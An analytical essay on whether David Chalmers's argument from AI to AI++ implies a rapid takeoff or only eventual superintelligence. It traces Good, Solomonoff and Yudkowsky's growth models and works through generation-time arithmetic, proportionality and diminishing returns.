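# Does Chalmers's argument from AI to AI++ show a rapid takeoff or only eventual superintelligence?

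## 1965 to 1996: how an argument about smarter machines acquired a timetable

In *The Singularity* (2010), the philosopher David Chalmers described in three stages how machines will become far more intelligent than people. First, people will build an artificial system about as intelligent as a human. Someone will then improve on it to make a system more intelligent than any human. Because intelligence is useful for designing machines, that system will design a better one, its successor will do the same, and after enough rounds there will be machines as far above the most intelligent person as that person is above a mouse.

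The statistician I. J. Good published the idea in 1965, 45 years before Chalmers wrote it out as premises and a conclusion. Most of the discussion in between took place outside universities, in internet forums and popular books. Chalmers's version let critics see which premise to deny and what denying it would commit them to.

He also wrote that human-level AI will come "before long" and that each later stage will come "soon after" the one before it. By "soon after" he meant within decades. Each claim holds only "absent defeaters", a defeater being anything that keeps intelligent systems from using their capacity to create intelligent systems, such as a nuclear war or a decision to stop. Somebody who accepts every premise may have accepted that a few years will separate the first human-level machine from one far beyond us, or only that far-superhuman machines will exist some day, perhaps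 after centuries of slow work.

Chalmers uses "AI" more narrowly than most people do. In his paper, AI is an artificial system at least as intelligent as an average human, and AI+ is one more intelligent than the most intelligent human. AI++, which he also calls superintelligence, is as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse. He measures intelligence by behaviour and leaves consciousness aside. The mouse comparison is loose. Uziel Awret (2012), in his *Introduction* to a journal symposium on the paper, wrote "ants" instead, and a larger gap means that more progress is needed to reach AI++.

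*Takeoff* is the passage from AI to AI++, and its speed depends on how long that passage takes, not on when it begins. A takeoff that runs from 2090 to 2091 is fast, even though it starts later than a slow one that runs from 2030 to 2400. *Intelligence explosion*, an entry on LessWrong, a forum where much of this debate took place, distinguishes "hard" from "soft" takeoff only by how quickly the process reaches its physical limits. The *eventual claim* is that AI++ will exist at some time, however long it takes to get there from AI. The *fast-takeoff claim* is that getting there takes on the order of years or less.

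Chalmers first states the argument without mentioning time: there will be AI+; if there is AI+, there will be AI++; so there will be AI++. He adds the time words a page later, as a refinement. The first version supports only the claim that there will eventually be superintelligence, which raises the question of where the timetable came from.

### Good's explosion has no rate

In a widely quoted passage of *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), Good defines an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any human. Since designing machines is one of those activities, he argues, such a machine could design better machines. There would then "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion, and human intelligence would fall far behind. An *intelligence explosion* here is a series of systems in which each designs a more intelligent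 successor.

Good's passage doesn't specify how long each machine takes to design the next. If it took thirty years, every sentence in the passage would still be true, but the explosion could take centuries. The word "explosion" suggests speed, but it is a metaphor, and Good gives no figure to support it. He also expected ultraintelligent machines to design all the later ones, and asked who he was to guess what principles they would use.

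In the same paper, Good calls it "more probable than not" that somebody will build an ultraintelligent machine within the twentieth century, as quoted on organism.earth. He is predicting when the series starts. Even combined with the explosion passage, this prediction doesn't specify how long after the first machine the far better ones would arrive.

Good had already published an opinion about the interval. In his IBM lecture *Speculations on Perceptrons and Other Automata*, Good (1959) expected "only a very short transition period" from a world without any good thinking machine to a world with plenty of superb ones. He thought that no mechanical brain would be really useful until it was close to some critical size, so the world would go from almost no useful machine intelligence to a great deal in one step. He also described machines designing machines, but that had little to do with his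 reason for expecting a short transition. He proposed more work on simulating intelligence with ordinary computers, which would lengthen the transition and give people a chance to adapt.

Good himself soon weakened the critical-size premise. Three years later, in *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence*, Good (1962) allowed that there might be a ceiling on machine intelligence, though he thought it more likely than not that there was none. With a ceiling, people might have to settle for machines "fantastically useful" for retrieving information and for other work needing only a modicum of intelligence. If such machines are possible, a machine can be useful below the critical size, and the 1959 case for a short transition loses its main support. A note in the 1962 essay explains that by "explosive" Good meant far faster than anything that had ever happened in any science, and he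 imagined giant strides every month on problems in medicine. These remarks concern how fast discoveries would come once the machines were at work, and leave open how long one machine would need to design its successor. An editorial note at the end of the essay objects that some problems may be so intractable that even a very good artificial intelligence would need a very long time to make headway on them.

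Alan Turing had expected a short interval even before Good. *AI Risk & Opportunity* (Muehlhauser 2012), a timeline of early ideas about AI risk, quotes him in 1951 on machines that "would not take long to outstrip our feeble powers". Neither Turing nor Good, in his early work, turned this expectation into a calculation.

Later writers often added the missing rate when they retold the 1965 passage. In *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Yudkowsky, Salamon and colleagues credit Good with proposing that self-improving machines would leave human intelligence behind "quickly", a word his passage lacks. Muehlhauser and Salamon (2012) define an intelligence explosion as a chain of events leading "fairly rapidly" from human-level AI to far more capable systems. By the time of *The Singularity: A Reply*, Chalmers too was defining the term as "a rapid increase in intelligence".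 Once speed is part of the definition, an argument for an intelligence explosion looks like an argument for a fast one, even though its premises have not changed.

### Solomonoff's equations

Ray Solomonoff, one of the founders of algorithmic complexity theory, gave the first worked-out timetable in *The time scale of artificial intelligence* (1985), which laid out a series of milestones. Milestone E is a machine with roughly human problem-solving ability in fields such as mathematics and science. At Milestone F, total artificial capacity equals that of the whole community of computer scientists, and at Milestone G it is many times greater. Solomonoff used a small model to describe the progress from F to G.

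The quantity that doubles is computing power per dollar. In 1985 it doubled about every four years, and Solomonoff credited this to the people working on computers. He then let machines join them. Let *c* be the size of the computer science community, human and artificial together, with *c* = 1 at the start. Let *x* be the computing power that a dollar buys, also 1 at the start, and let *R* be the amount spent each year on artificial researchers. His first equation is

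dc/dt = R·x

The community grows by whatever the year's money buys. The second is

d(ln x)/dt = A·c

A community twice as large improves computers at twice the percentage rate. Setting A = (ln 2)/4, or about 0.173, reproduces the familiar doubling every four years when *c* is held at 1. When artificial researchers match the human community in number, the doubling time falls from four years to two.

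Dividing one equation by the other and integrating removes *x*, and leaves

dc/dt = A(c² − 1)/2 + R

In ordinary exponential growth, the yearly increase is proportional to the size, so every doubling takes the same time. Here the increase is proportional to the square of the size, so once *c* is large, each doubling takes half as long as the one before. Infinitely many doublings then fit into a finite time, and *c* goes to infinity at a definite date. Without the artificial researchers, *c* stays at 1 and computers keep improving every four years as before.

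How far away that date is depends on annual spending, *R*. Solomonoff gives 4.62 years for *R* = 1, where a year's spending at the starting price would buy the equivalent of the whole human community. He gives 11.11 years for *R* = 0.1 and 21.51 for *R* = 0.01. These figures are slightly high, since solving the equation exactly gives about 4.5, 11.0 and 21.4. For *R* = 0.001, the date is about 34 years away. All these cases have a mathematical singularity, but only the best-funded one looks like a takeoff measured in a few years.

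With *R* = 0.1, the community takes about 5.3 years to double. It reaches ten times its starting size after about 9.8 years and a hundred times after about 10.9, a few weeks before the limit. Growth during the first half of this period would look brisk but unremarkable.

Solomonoff chose *R* = 0.1 for his own projection. He guessed that hardware with the power of a human brain cost ten million dollars in 1985, so ten thousand such machines would cost 100 billion. Forty years of halving prices would bring that down to 100 million, and spending ten million a year would then reach the infinity point in about eleven years. He did not believe growth would become infinite, since an infinity in a scientific equation usually means that the equation stopped being valid somewhere before that point. He claimed only a hundredfold growth in the eleven years. He identified the continued exponential fall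 in the cost of computing as the projection's weakest assumption. Vacuum tubes, transistors and integrated circuits had sustained the fall so far, but the expectation that undiscovered technologies would continue it was only "a faith based on performance of the past".

The equations are based on the assumption that the same amount of research effort always halves the price of computing, no matter how many times the price has already halved. If each halving takes more effort than the last, the limit point comes later, and if the effort rises steeply enough, there is no limit point.

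Solomonoff's own figures add up to a slower timetable than his reputation suggests. He allowed about ten years from the first human-level machine to Milestone F, and eleven more to G. That is roughly two decades from AI to a research community a hundred times the size of the human one. Milestone G describes more researchers rather than researchers far beyond human intelligence, though he thought the second might follow from the first. In an afterthought that his equations do not reflect, he argued that *n* times the processing power in a single large machine gives much more than *n* times the science, because the machine's parts can share everything, as two experts in one head could and two in a room could not.

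### Four years to infinity

Eliezer Yudkowsky, later a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, produced the version that people remember, in a 1996 web essay called *Staring into the Singularity*. Computing speed doubles every two years of researchers' work. Now let the researchers be machines of human ability, running on the computers they are improving. The first doubling takes two years. After it the researchers think twice as fast, so the next two years' worth of work takes them one year on the calendar. The doubling after that takes six months, then three months, and so on:

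2 + 1 + 0.5 + 0.25 + … = 2 / (1 − ½) = 4 years

After ten doublings, 3.996 years have passed and the machines run 1,024 times faster than at the start. The infinitely many remaining doublings fit into the next day and a half. This is a *speed explosion*, a series of design cycles in which each takes less time than the last because the designers run faster.

The sum has a limit because the terms shrink, and the limit depends on how fast they shrink. If each doubling took 95 percent as long as the previous one, instead of 50 percent, the limit would be 40 years. If every doubling took two years, there would be no limit, only steady exponential growth.

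Yudkowsky's argument drew immediate objections on the Extropians mailing list, where he had posted it. The economist Robin Hanson (1996) replied in two sentences that computer power is not the same as smartness, and that somebody would have to show that it doubles every two *subjective* years. The second objection is more fundamental, because historical doubling times came from human engineers who had factories, experiments and a whole economy around them, all running at ordinary speed. If progress in chips depends partly on waiting for a fabrication plant, a designer who thinks a thousand times faster spends most of the time waiting. On the same list, Eugene Leitl (1996) disputed the argument's starting point. He said that memory bandwidth was hardly rising, and he thought hardware had already entered its "saturation zone".

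Yudkowsky gave up the series as a prediction within two years. In a 1998 post he called it an illustration of positive feedback and said that "Recursive Moore's Law" did not describe a plausible situation, since nothing justified extending the doubling time forever or assuming that artificial researchers would have exactly human abilities. But he also called the series a *pessimistic* projection, because it left out nanotechnology, quantum computing and increases in intelligence as opposed to speed. He put the singularity between one hour and one year after the first machine of more than human ability, and supported this estimate with a general appeal to feedback and no arithmetic. The only derivation that yields a definite short interval is therefore one Yudkowsky did not believe, and he gave no derivation for his own, shorter estimate. He later wrote that the kind of singularity he worked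 on had little to do with Moore's Law.

### Two explosions that can come apart

Chalmers reports Good's argument and Yudkowsky's series on neighbouring pages, and notes that the intelligence explosion and the speed explosion are logically independent. He credits Solomonoff with the speed explosion, and adds in a footnote that Solomonoff also describes a "population explosion" of artificial researchers. The footnote fits Solomonoff's equations better, because *c* is the number of researchers and their thinking speed doesn't increase.

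Suppose an intelligence explosion happens without a speed explosion. Each system designs a successor 10 percent more intelligent than itself, but the *generation time*, the calendar time needed to produce that successor, stays at ten years. If AI++ is a hundred times as intelligent as the first system, on some sensible measure, then Good's conclusion is true, but reaching AI++ takes 49 generations, or 490 years, which is longer than anyone alive at the start will live.

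A speed explosion could happen without an intelligence explosion if designers of fixed, human-level intelligence kept doubling the speed of the hardware they run on. At a thousand times human speed, they would do a year of thinking in under nine hours, but they would be no more intelligent, because Chalmers stipulates that speed alone does not count as intelligence. Someone replying to Hanson on the Extropians list endorsed this idea, arguing that advances in speed would be enough once machines had human intelligence.

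Chalmers then combines the two. Suppose each machine needs two subjective years to build a successor that is twice as fast and 10 percent more intelligent. If this continues without limit, speed and intelligence both pass every finite level within four years. If each generation instead takes two calendar years, 49 generations take 98 years. With speed doubling each time, the same 49 generations take just under four. The intelligence gains are identical in both cases, so the whole difference in time comes from an assumption about speed that Good's argument does not contain.

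The argument for AI++ includes no timetable, and the separate argument about speed does not, by itself, get past AI. A defender can fairly say that human-level designers who live through a thousand years of work in one calendar year would very probably find the way to AI+. That seems right to a point, but it assumes that design is held back by a lack of thinking time, which Hanson's second objection puts in doubt. Progress can also accelerate without faster thinkers. In *Here are 15 Selected posts from the Vinge singularity discussion*, a contributor to an online debate about the science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge observed that progress had sped up enormously over a hundred thousand years while human brains ran at the same speed.

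As Chalmers says, physics rules out the literal infinities. He still thinks the two arguments together suggest that speed and intelligence could go far beyond human capacity "in a relatively short time". That claim relies on the speed explosion as much as on Good's argument.

### The dates

Most of the early forecasts predicted a year for the arrival of AI or AI+, and they are better known than the models. Vinge's essay *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993) brought the word "singularity" into wider use, and the inventor Ray Kurzweil popularised it again in 2005.

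| Forecaster | Made in | Forecast | Date given | Position in October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 1959 | A really useful artificial brain | About 1972 to 1989 | Missed |
| Good | 1962 | Machines that set off an explosion in science | 1978 | Missed |
| Good | 1965 | An ultraintelligent machine | By 2000 | Missed |
| Vinge | 1993 | Greater-than-human intelligence | 2005 to 2030 | Window still open |
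| Yudkowsky | 1996 | A singularity | By 2021 | Missed |
| Kurzweil | 2005 | Human-level AI | By 2030 | Not yet due |

Every forecast in the table whose date has passed was wrong. These failures are evidence against the forecasters' estimates of when takeoff would begin, but they are very little evidence about how long it would last. Solomonoff separated the two questions better than most. He estimated that the general theory of problem solving, on which his later milestones depended, would take anywhere from one to fifty years, but he gave fairly definite figures for the steps after human-level AI.

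A late start could even shorten the takeoff. Vinge expected software to be the tricky part, with many false starts, so he thought self-aware machines would arrive only after hardware had become substantially more powerful than the brain. Chalmers also took software to be the bottleneck and distrusted forecasts based on hardware trends. If they are right, computers will get faster during the delay, and the first human-level system will be able to use them. Before 2000, the philosopher Nick Bostrom had already treated the arrival of human-level AI and the speed of takeoff as separate questions. In *How Long Before Superintelligence?*, he argued for superhuman AI within the first third of the twenty-first century, and then asked how quickly superintelligence would follow once machines had reached the human level.

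## 2010: what "before long" and "soon after" commit the argument to

Chalmers put a date for AI and a limit on the takeoff into the same four-line argument. With the time words in place, it runs like this:

1. AI will exist before long, absent defeaters.
2. If AI exists, AI+ will exist soon after, absent defeaters.
3. If AI+ exists, AI++ will exist soon after, absent defeaters.
4. So AI++ will exist before too long, absent defeaters.

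He also defines "before long" as within centuries and "soon after" as within decades. "Before too long" is the sum of one "before long" and two "soon after"s, which he again treats as "within centuries", allowing an extra century or so.

When Chalmers gave the argument as a talk, each premise included the word "soon" but the conclusion gave no time, according to an account published by IEET, a technology-ethics institute. It would be true even if AI++ first appeared in the year 9000. The paper's version sets a time limit, though a distant one.

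Chalmers deliberately defined "before long" as within centuries to keep the prediction "conservative rather than radical". Many advocates of the idea expected human-level AI within decades. He would have been surprised to see it before about 2040, but thought it more likely than not before 2100. He was also cautious in defining "soon after" as "within decades". He writes that "within years" would "not be unreasonable", and that some people would suggest days or less for the step from AI+ to AI++, but that the longer period makes the claim safer and still leaves it interesting. In his 2012 reply to critics, Chalmers says he had relied on the centuries to make his case for premise 1 more plausible, and that tighter readings of both phrases are possible.

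Chalmers defends the claim that each step after AI takes decades at most, and mentions a hunch that each takes years. Showing that a takeoff in a few years is impossible would refute the hunch but not the argument. Anyone who cites the argument as proof of such a takeoff is treating the hunch as the claim, and needs stronger support for premises 2 and 3 than Chalmers set out to give.

### Three histories that test the time words

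"Within decades" sets only an upper limit on the delay between AI and AI+, so the claim would still be true if AI+ arrived almost immediately after AI. Chalmers also mentions that people might reach AI+ by enhancing human brains without building AI first, in which case there would be no delay.

An upper limit on the delay also doesn't determine how machine intelligence rises during it. Over thirty years, it could rise by the same small amount each year, or stay flat for 29 years and then leap. The limit does imply a minimum average speed, because the move from AI+ to AI++ must take less than a century. That would be very fast by the standards of human history, but it is a much weaker claim than a fast takeoff.

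Only premises 2 and 3 limit the length of the takeoff. Their "soon after" counts from the arrival of AI or AI+, while the conclusion's "before too long" counts from 2010, when Chalmers was writing. The conclusion therefore sets a deadline for AI++ without specifying how long after AI it will arrive.

Three invented histories show the difference. Suppose that no defeater, such as a war or a ban, occurs in any of them.

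| History | AI | AI+ | AI++ | Length of takeoff | Premise 2 | Premise 3 | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2150 | 2200 | 2260 | 110 years | True | True | True |
| B | 2040 | 2041 | Ten days later | About a year | True | True | True |
| C | 2040 | 2180 | 2300 | 260 years | False | False | True |

Premise 1 is true in all three histories because AI arrives within centuries of 2010. In history A, people who are adults when the first AI appears die long before AI++. In history B, the takeoff takes less time than many governments need to pass a law. A's takeoff is more than a hundred times as long as B's, yet both histories satisfy all four lines of the argument, so knowing that those lines are true would not tell anyone which future to prepare for.

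History A uses roughly the extra century or so that Chalmers allows for the two steps together, though a reader might object that fifty or sixty years is too long to count as "within decades". If "decades" means only two or three, history A no longer qualifies, but a history with twenty years for each step does, and its takeoff is still nearly forty times as long as B's.

In history C, AI+ arrives 140 years after AI, and AI++ takes another 120. Neither delay is "within decades" if decades are kept distinct from centuries, so premises 2 and 3 are both false. The conclusion is still true, because AI++ arrives 290 years after 2010. Someone who remembers only the conclusion, superintelligence within centuries, therefore can't infer a takeoff speed from it. If "centuries" means up to three and "decades" up to nine, the deadline for AI++ is 2490. With AI arriving in 2040, the conclusion alone allows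 a takeoff of up to 450 years, whereas premises 2 and 3 allow at most 180.

If "within years" replaces "within decades", B still passes but A now fails, because premises 2 and 3 together amount to the fast-takeoff claim.

Hanson, in *When Is "Soon"?*, suggests defining the word by what else happens first, rather than by counting calendar years. If somebody tells him he will die of cancer soon, he needs to know whether that will happen before researchers find a cure, or before he has finished raising his children. By this standard, the fifty years between AI and AI+ in history A are long if people need ten years to learn how to control human-level machines, but short if they need a hundred. Chalmers's stipulations give only the number of years, so a reader who accepts them still has to ask what else will happen in that time.

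### Why AI+ should follow soon after AI

The argument for premise 3 depends on machines designing better machines. Premise 2 has separate support that holds even if the people who built the first AI are the ones who improve it.

Chalmers begins by observing that newer computing products soon make older ones obsolete. He likewise expects people to build a more intelligent AI soon after they build a human-level one. But a more intelligent system need not be AI+, which has to surpass every human. A model that reasoned like a good engineer would make one that reasoned like an average engineer obsolete, but would still be well short of AI+. The history of computing products supports expecting quick improvement, but it doesn't show how many rounds of improvement it would take to reach AI+.

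His fuller argument depends on what he calls an *extendible method*, a way of creating AI that people can easily improve so that it yields more intelligent systems. The steps are:

- If there is AI, an extendible method will produce it.
- If an extendible method produces AI, people will be able to extend the method soon after.
- Extending the method will yield AI+.

Chalmers says that only the claim about how people will produce AI needs defending, because the rest follows from the definition.

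The argument's claim about timing depends on the word "easily" in the definition of an extendible method. If the definition required only that people could improve the method, however much effort it took, then the method that produces AI would almost certainly be extendible, because almost any technique can be improved. But the improvement could take two hundred years, so the argument would show only that AI+ will come at some time after AI.

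With "easily" back in the definition, quick extension follows, but only because calling a method extendible already implies that improving it won't take long. Whether the method that produces AI will be extendible in this sense is then an open question, and it is mostly about how long improving the method would take.

Chalmers answers by going through the likely methods. Programmers can find several ways to improve almost any program, so they could probably improve a directly programmed AI. If machine learning produces AI, people can improve the learning algorithm and extend the learning process. If artificial evolution produces it, they can improve the evolutionary algorithm and run it longer. These are good reasons to expect improvement, but weaker reasons to expect it soon. Chalmers himself says that every path to AI has proved surprisingly difficult, and that pioneers of one method after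 another were disappointed after making optimistic predictions. A method that needed generations of work to reach the human level could need more generations to surpass it.

Chalmers also gives having children as an example of a method that produces human-level intelligence but is not obviously extendible. He points out that better sex does not lead to more intelligent babies, although genetic engineering might one day change that. So a method's reaching the human level is not by itself evidence that people can easily extend it.

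Awret reports that the AI researcher Drew McDermott argued that nobody can guarantee hardware will be extendible, because breakthroughs in hardware design are discontinuous and unpredictable. McDermott also objected that no method is extendible without limit. Chalmers replied that premise 2 requires only a small, finite extension, enough to get from AI to AI+. This answers the objection about limits but not the one about unpredictability, because even a small step can depend on a breakthrough that takes sixty years.

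### How wide is the human range?

Whether the step is small depends on how many years of AI progress separate the average person from the most intelligent. AI Impacts, a research group that studies the pace of AI development, has collected figures for single tasks. Chess programs took around fifty years to go from beginner to superhuman level, and programs for the video game StarCraft took about twenty years to go from beginner to high professional level. Image classifiers took three years to go from untrained to trained human level on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled pictures. *Time for AI to cross the human range in English draughts* (2020) gives a figure of about 38 years, and *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go* (2020) gives more than 30.

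These figures depend heavily on where the count begins. According to the 2017 Slate Star Codex post *Where The Falling Einstein Meets The Rising Mouse*, Go programs took twenty years to get from below the level of children playing with a heavy handicap to above every human player. But a program beat a world champion only six months after one first beat a professional in a fair game. Someone who first looked at Go near the end of the twenty years would have seen a very fast takeoff. The post also cites Katja Grace of AI Impacts on chess, which gives the opposite impression because programs improved gradually from beating the worst players to beating the best over roughly the whole history of computers.

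Premise 2 measures from the average person, who plays chess or Go at about a beginner's level, if at all, so the longer counts apply. By those counts, every crossing took decades or less, but only the one in image classification took a few years. This supports the value Chalmers stipulated fairly well, but only weakly supports the one he called "not unreasonable".

The comparison is rough. AI+ has to exceed people in intelligence generally, which may take longer than exceeding them at one game. But people trying to build AI+ would have human-level machines to help them, which the engineers who improved the game programs did not, and this could shorten the time.

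Chalmers also considers a more basic reason to doubt premise 2, which is that human intelligence might be a local maximum, with no easy path from systems like us to more intelligent ones. He finds this not very plausible but doesn't rule it out. An opponent who takes this view can still accept that AI+ will exist one day. If the path is hard but somebody eventually finds it, premise 2 is false and the eventual claim can still be true.

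### Brain emulation

The hard case for premise 2 is brain emulation, which simulates a brain's internal processes closely enough to reproduce roughly how its owner behaves. Improving the method makes the copy more accurate, so even a perfect copy of an average person would have only average intelligence. Chalmers accepts this and says that emulation alone will not lead to AI+.

This is awkward for him because emulation is also his main reason for believing that there will be AI at all. He argues that the brain is a machine, that people will be able to emulate it within centuries, and that the result will be AI. He also argues for premise 1 on the grounds that if evolution could produce human-level intelligence without foresight, people should be able to produce it too. But after critics raised doubts about this evolutionary argument, Chalmers made it secondary to emulation. He therefore relies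 most on the route to AI that is least certain to lead to AI+ soon. He does think that if AI is possible at all, a learning or evolutionary process should be able to produce it, and the difficulty doesn't arise if such a process produces AI before emulation does.

If emulation produces the first AI, Chalmers needs a longer argument. He allows that a non-extendible method may produce AI, provided that it leads soon after to an extendible one. Emulated brains running on faster hardware, or in large clusters, might find a way to AI+ much sooner than people would. People might also modify the emulations to make them more intelligent, or use them to study how thinking works. All of this seems likely to help, but Chalmers must also show that an extendible method would follow "soon after", and he doesn't estimate how long the search for one would take with that help.

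The answer depends on how much work the search requires. Suppose it would take one person a million years. A thousand emulated researchers, each running at a hundred times human speed, do 100,000 years of work per calendar year and finish in ten years. If the search would take one person ten million years, they need a century, which is longer than "within decades" allows. Both figures assume that the researchers never have to wait for an experiment.

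## 2010 to 2012: the step to AI++ and the time it leaves out

Premise 3 involves a much larger increase in intelligence than premise 2, because AI+ may be only slightly more intelligent than the most intelligent human, while AI++ has to be far more intelligent. Chalmers argues for premise 3 by mathematical induction: a series starts with a first machine, each machine produces the next, and a long enough series reaches AI++.

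He calls the first AI+ AI₁, and its creator, which may be a person or a machine, AI₀. The difference in intelligence between the two is δ (delta), and one system is "significantly" more intelligent than another if it is ahead by at least δ. After AI₁, each system in the series has to be the work of the one before it and significantly more intelligent than its maker. The argument runs:

- If there is AI+, there is an AI₁.
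- Whenever there is an AIₙ, there will be an AIₙ₊₁, absent defeaters.
- If the series never stops, there will be AI++.
- So if there is AI+, there will be AI++, absent defeaters.

An opponent could accept an endless series and still deny that it ever gets to AI++, because steps of size δ might not add up to so large a gap. Chalmers rules this out by suggesting that δ is a ratio and that AI++ is some fixed multiple of human intelligence, such as 100. The number of generations is then the power to which δ must rise to reach 100:

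n = log_δ 100 = ln 100 / ln δ

If each system is 10 percent more intelligent than its maker, δ is 1.1 and the formula gives 48.3, which rounds up to the 49 generations in the earlier examples. Gains of 5 percent need 95 generations, gains of 50 percent need 12, and doubling intelligence each time needs 7.

The figure of 100 is a placeholder for a gap that nobody knows how to measure, but the number of generations isn't very sensitive to it. Chalmers considers a case in which the ability that lets machines design better machines, such as programming, has to rise a thousandfold to produce a hundredfold rise in another ability that people care about. With gains of 10 percent per generation, that takes 73 generations instead of 49.

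The meaning of "10 percent more intelligent" depends on the scale. Chalmers concedes that if the argument works on one measure of intelligence, it will almost certainly fail on some rescaled version of that measure, perhaps a logarithmic one, so he restricts the argument to measures that fit people's intuitive judgements. Toby Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, gives an example from chess. Programs have improved roughly linearly in Elo points, the usual chess rating, but Elo is the logarithm of a more basic measure of strength, on which the same programs have improved exponentially. Changing the scale changes the size of each gain but not the date on which a particular machine is first switched on.

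### A capacity with no deadline

Chalmers's claim that every AIₙ will produce an AIₙ₊₁ relies on the *proportionality thesis*, the assumption that an increase in intelligence brings at least a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. A machine 10 percent more intelligent than its maker can then design something 10 percent better than its maker's best work, which is the machine itself.

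For the thesis, Chalmers needs only some class of systems whose members can keep producing better members of the same class for a limited number of generations. He suggests 100 generations, over which gains of just under 5 percent per generation would compound to a hundredfold increase.

Chalmers defends the thesis by noting that small differences in design ability seem to make a large difference to what people design. Turing could design a computer, while an average person could design nothing of importance. Chalmers expects a 10 percent increase in ability to bring breakthroughs that make the next increase considerably larger than 10 percent. He also doubts that the series would get stuck at a local peak, because a mind can be improved in so many directions and because designers can leap to a promising region some distance away instead of moving there in small steps. The comparison with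 Turing is suggestive, but it is between two humans, and the thesis has to hold far above the human range. The philosopher David Thorstad later made the thesis a main target of his attack on the singularity hypothesis.

In his 2012 reply, Chalmers describes a good test of the reasoning that came from a teacher in the audience at Berkeley. A superteacher is defined as one who teaches better than any existing teacher. By the same reasoning, since training teachers is a kind of teaching, a superteacher could train even better teachers, and there would "unquestionably" be a teaching explosion. Chalmers answers that a teacher who is 10 percent better may not produce pupils who are 10 percent better at teaching, and that the limits of the brain may bring diminishing returns.

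Teaching also illustrates a problem that he doesn't mention. Even if every teacher could train a better one, each generation of pupils would still need some twenty years to grow up, and that would limit the speed of the teaching explosion.

The proportionality thesis allows a similar wait for machines. In his formal version, Chalmers defines a system's design capacity as the highest level of intelligence it can give to something it creates, with no time limit. Two machines therefore have the same capacity if the most intelligent successors they can build are equally intelligent, even if one needs an afternoon to build its successor and the other needs 300 years.

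After completing the induction, Chalmers notes that its conclusion omits the words "soon after", and he argues for them in one sentence. He says AI+ systems will run on hardware much faster than our own, so each step from AI+ onward is likely to be much faster than the step from humans to AI+.

That sentence compares the speed of one step with another, but there may be dozens of steps. Suppose people took twenty years to get from AI to AI+, and machines complete each later step ten times as fast. Each later step then takes two years, so 49 of them take 98 years. Every one is "much faster" than the human step, but AI++ arrives too late to count as "within decades" on any ordinary reading.

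### The same gains on different timetables

The time from AI+ to AI++ is the sum of the generation times:

total time = T₁ + T₂ + … + T₄₉

T₁ is the time the first generation takes, T₂ the time the second takes, and so on. In every row of the table below, each machine is 10 percent more intelligent than its maker and the first generation takes two years. The proportionality thesis holds in every row.

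| Each generation takes | Time for the 49th generation | Time for all 49 |
|---|---|---|
| Half as long as the last | 0.2 microseconds | Just under 4 years |
| 10 percent less time than the last | 5 days | 20 years |
| 5 percent less time than the last | 2 months | 37 years |
| The same time as the last | 2 years | 98 years |
| 5 percent more time than the last | 21 years | 397 years |
| 10 percent more time than the last | 194 years | 2,114 years |

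Only the top row shows a fast takeoff, meaning one that takes a few years, and no real machine could follow it to the end. The 48th machine would have to design, build and start its successor in 0.2 microseconds, in which light travels about 60 metres. The total rises from four years to seven and a half if every generation takes at least a month, and to 50 years if every generation takes at least a year.

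Ord thinks such a floor is very likely. He points out that the feedback loops through which AI could improve AI differ enormously in length. A system can take just seconds to rewrite the surrounding software that tells it how to use its tools and organise its work. Improving the initial training of a new model takes months. Designing a successor to the lithography machines that print today's most advanced chips takes decades. The quickest loops change only a small part of what makes a system good at research, so he expects them to run out of improvements soon if everything else stays the same. If generation time has a floor and the percentage gain is constant, progress settles into ordinary exponential growth, though possibly at a very high rate.

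Ord also gives two conditions for such a series to reach infinity by a definite date, as it does in Solomonoff's equations. The generation times must add up to a finite total, even over infinitely many generations, and the gains must add up without limit. Both conditions are necessary, so if the generation times never fall below some minimum, capability stays finite at every date, however large each gain is.

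Ord's result doesn't rule out a fast takeoff, because AI++ is a finite distance away and a series can get there quickly without ever reaching infinity. Suppose the first generation takes two years, the second takes half as long as the first, the third takes a third as long as the first, and so on. The total time grows without limit, so capability doesn't become infinite at any date, but the 49 generations needed to reach AI++ take only nine years. A series that does reach infinity can be slow. If each generation takes 99 percent as long as the one before, capability reaches AI++ after 78 years and becomes infinite after 200. Ord warns that a constant tenfold speed-up would pack a decade of progress into each year, which could be dangerous even if capability never became infinite.

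The first few generations would also reveal little about the total. The second generation takes 24 months in the 98-year row and about 25 months in the 397-year row. Research is so irregular that few people could tell such schedules apart while living through them. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) reaches a related result with a model in which each improvement feeds back into research after a delay. The delay determines how soon people can see which kind of growth they are in, and a process that has just become self-accelerating may at first look like ordinary acceleration. To tell the difference, researchers would have to estimate, over several development cycles, how much each advance helps with the next and how much harder the next one has become, because the slope of a benchmark score would not be enough.

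### Smaller gains and longer generations

People who doubt the explosion often say that returns will diminish. This can mean that each generation brings a smaller gain, or that each takes longer to bring the same gain.

Chalmers discusses smaller gains, and regards them as perhaps the most serious structural obstacle to his argument. In his example, a 10 percent increase leads to a 5 percent increase, then to 2.5 percent, and so on. Multiplying them gives

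1.10 × 1.05 × 1.025 × 1.0125 × … ≈ 1.21

In this series, intelligence levels off at about 1.21 times its starting level. It reaches 1.18 after three generations, and all later generations together add very little. In this case the machines never reach AI++, however long they work. Both the claim of a rapid takeoff and the claim of eventual superintelligence are false, at least for this route to AI++.

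But halving is a very steep decline, and gains that shrink more slowly can still lead to AI++. If each gain is 99 percent as large as the last (10 percent, 9.9 percent, 9.8 percent), the series still levels off, but at about 17,000 times the starting point. It passes 100 times the starting point after 65 generations, only 16 more than with constant gains. If each gain is 97 percent as large as the last, the limit is about 26 times the starting point, and there is no AI++. So a critic who has shown that returns diminish must also show that they diminish steeply enough to prevent AI++, and the difference between 99 and 97 percent would be very hard to measure.

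Growth can also continue without limit but be extremely slow. For example, the gains could be 10 percent, 5 percent, 3.3 percent, 2.5 percent and so on, with the nth gain equal to 10/n percent. Intelligence would eventually pass any finite level, so the eventual claim would be true, but reaching 100 times the starting level would take about 60 billion billion generations. At one second per generation, that is nearly two trillion years, more than a hundred times the present age of the universe.

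If generations take longer, each machine is still 10 percent better than its maker, so the proportionality thesis holds and AI++ still arrives after 49 generations. But if each generation takes 5 percent longer than the last, AI++ is nearly four centuries away. Someone who believes that research gets harder as it advances can therefore deny a fast takeoff without disputing any step of Chalmers's induction.

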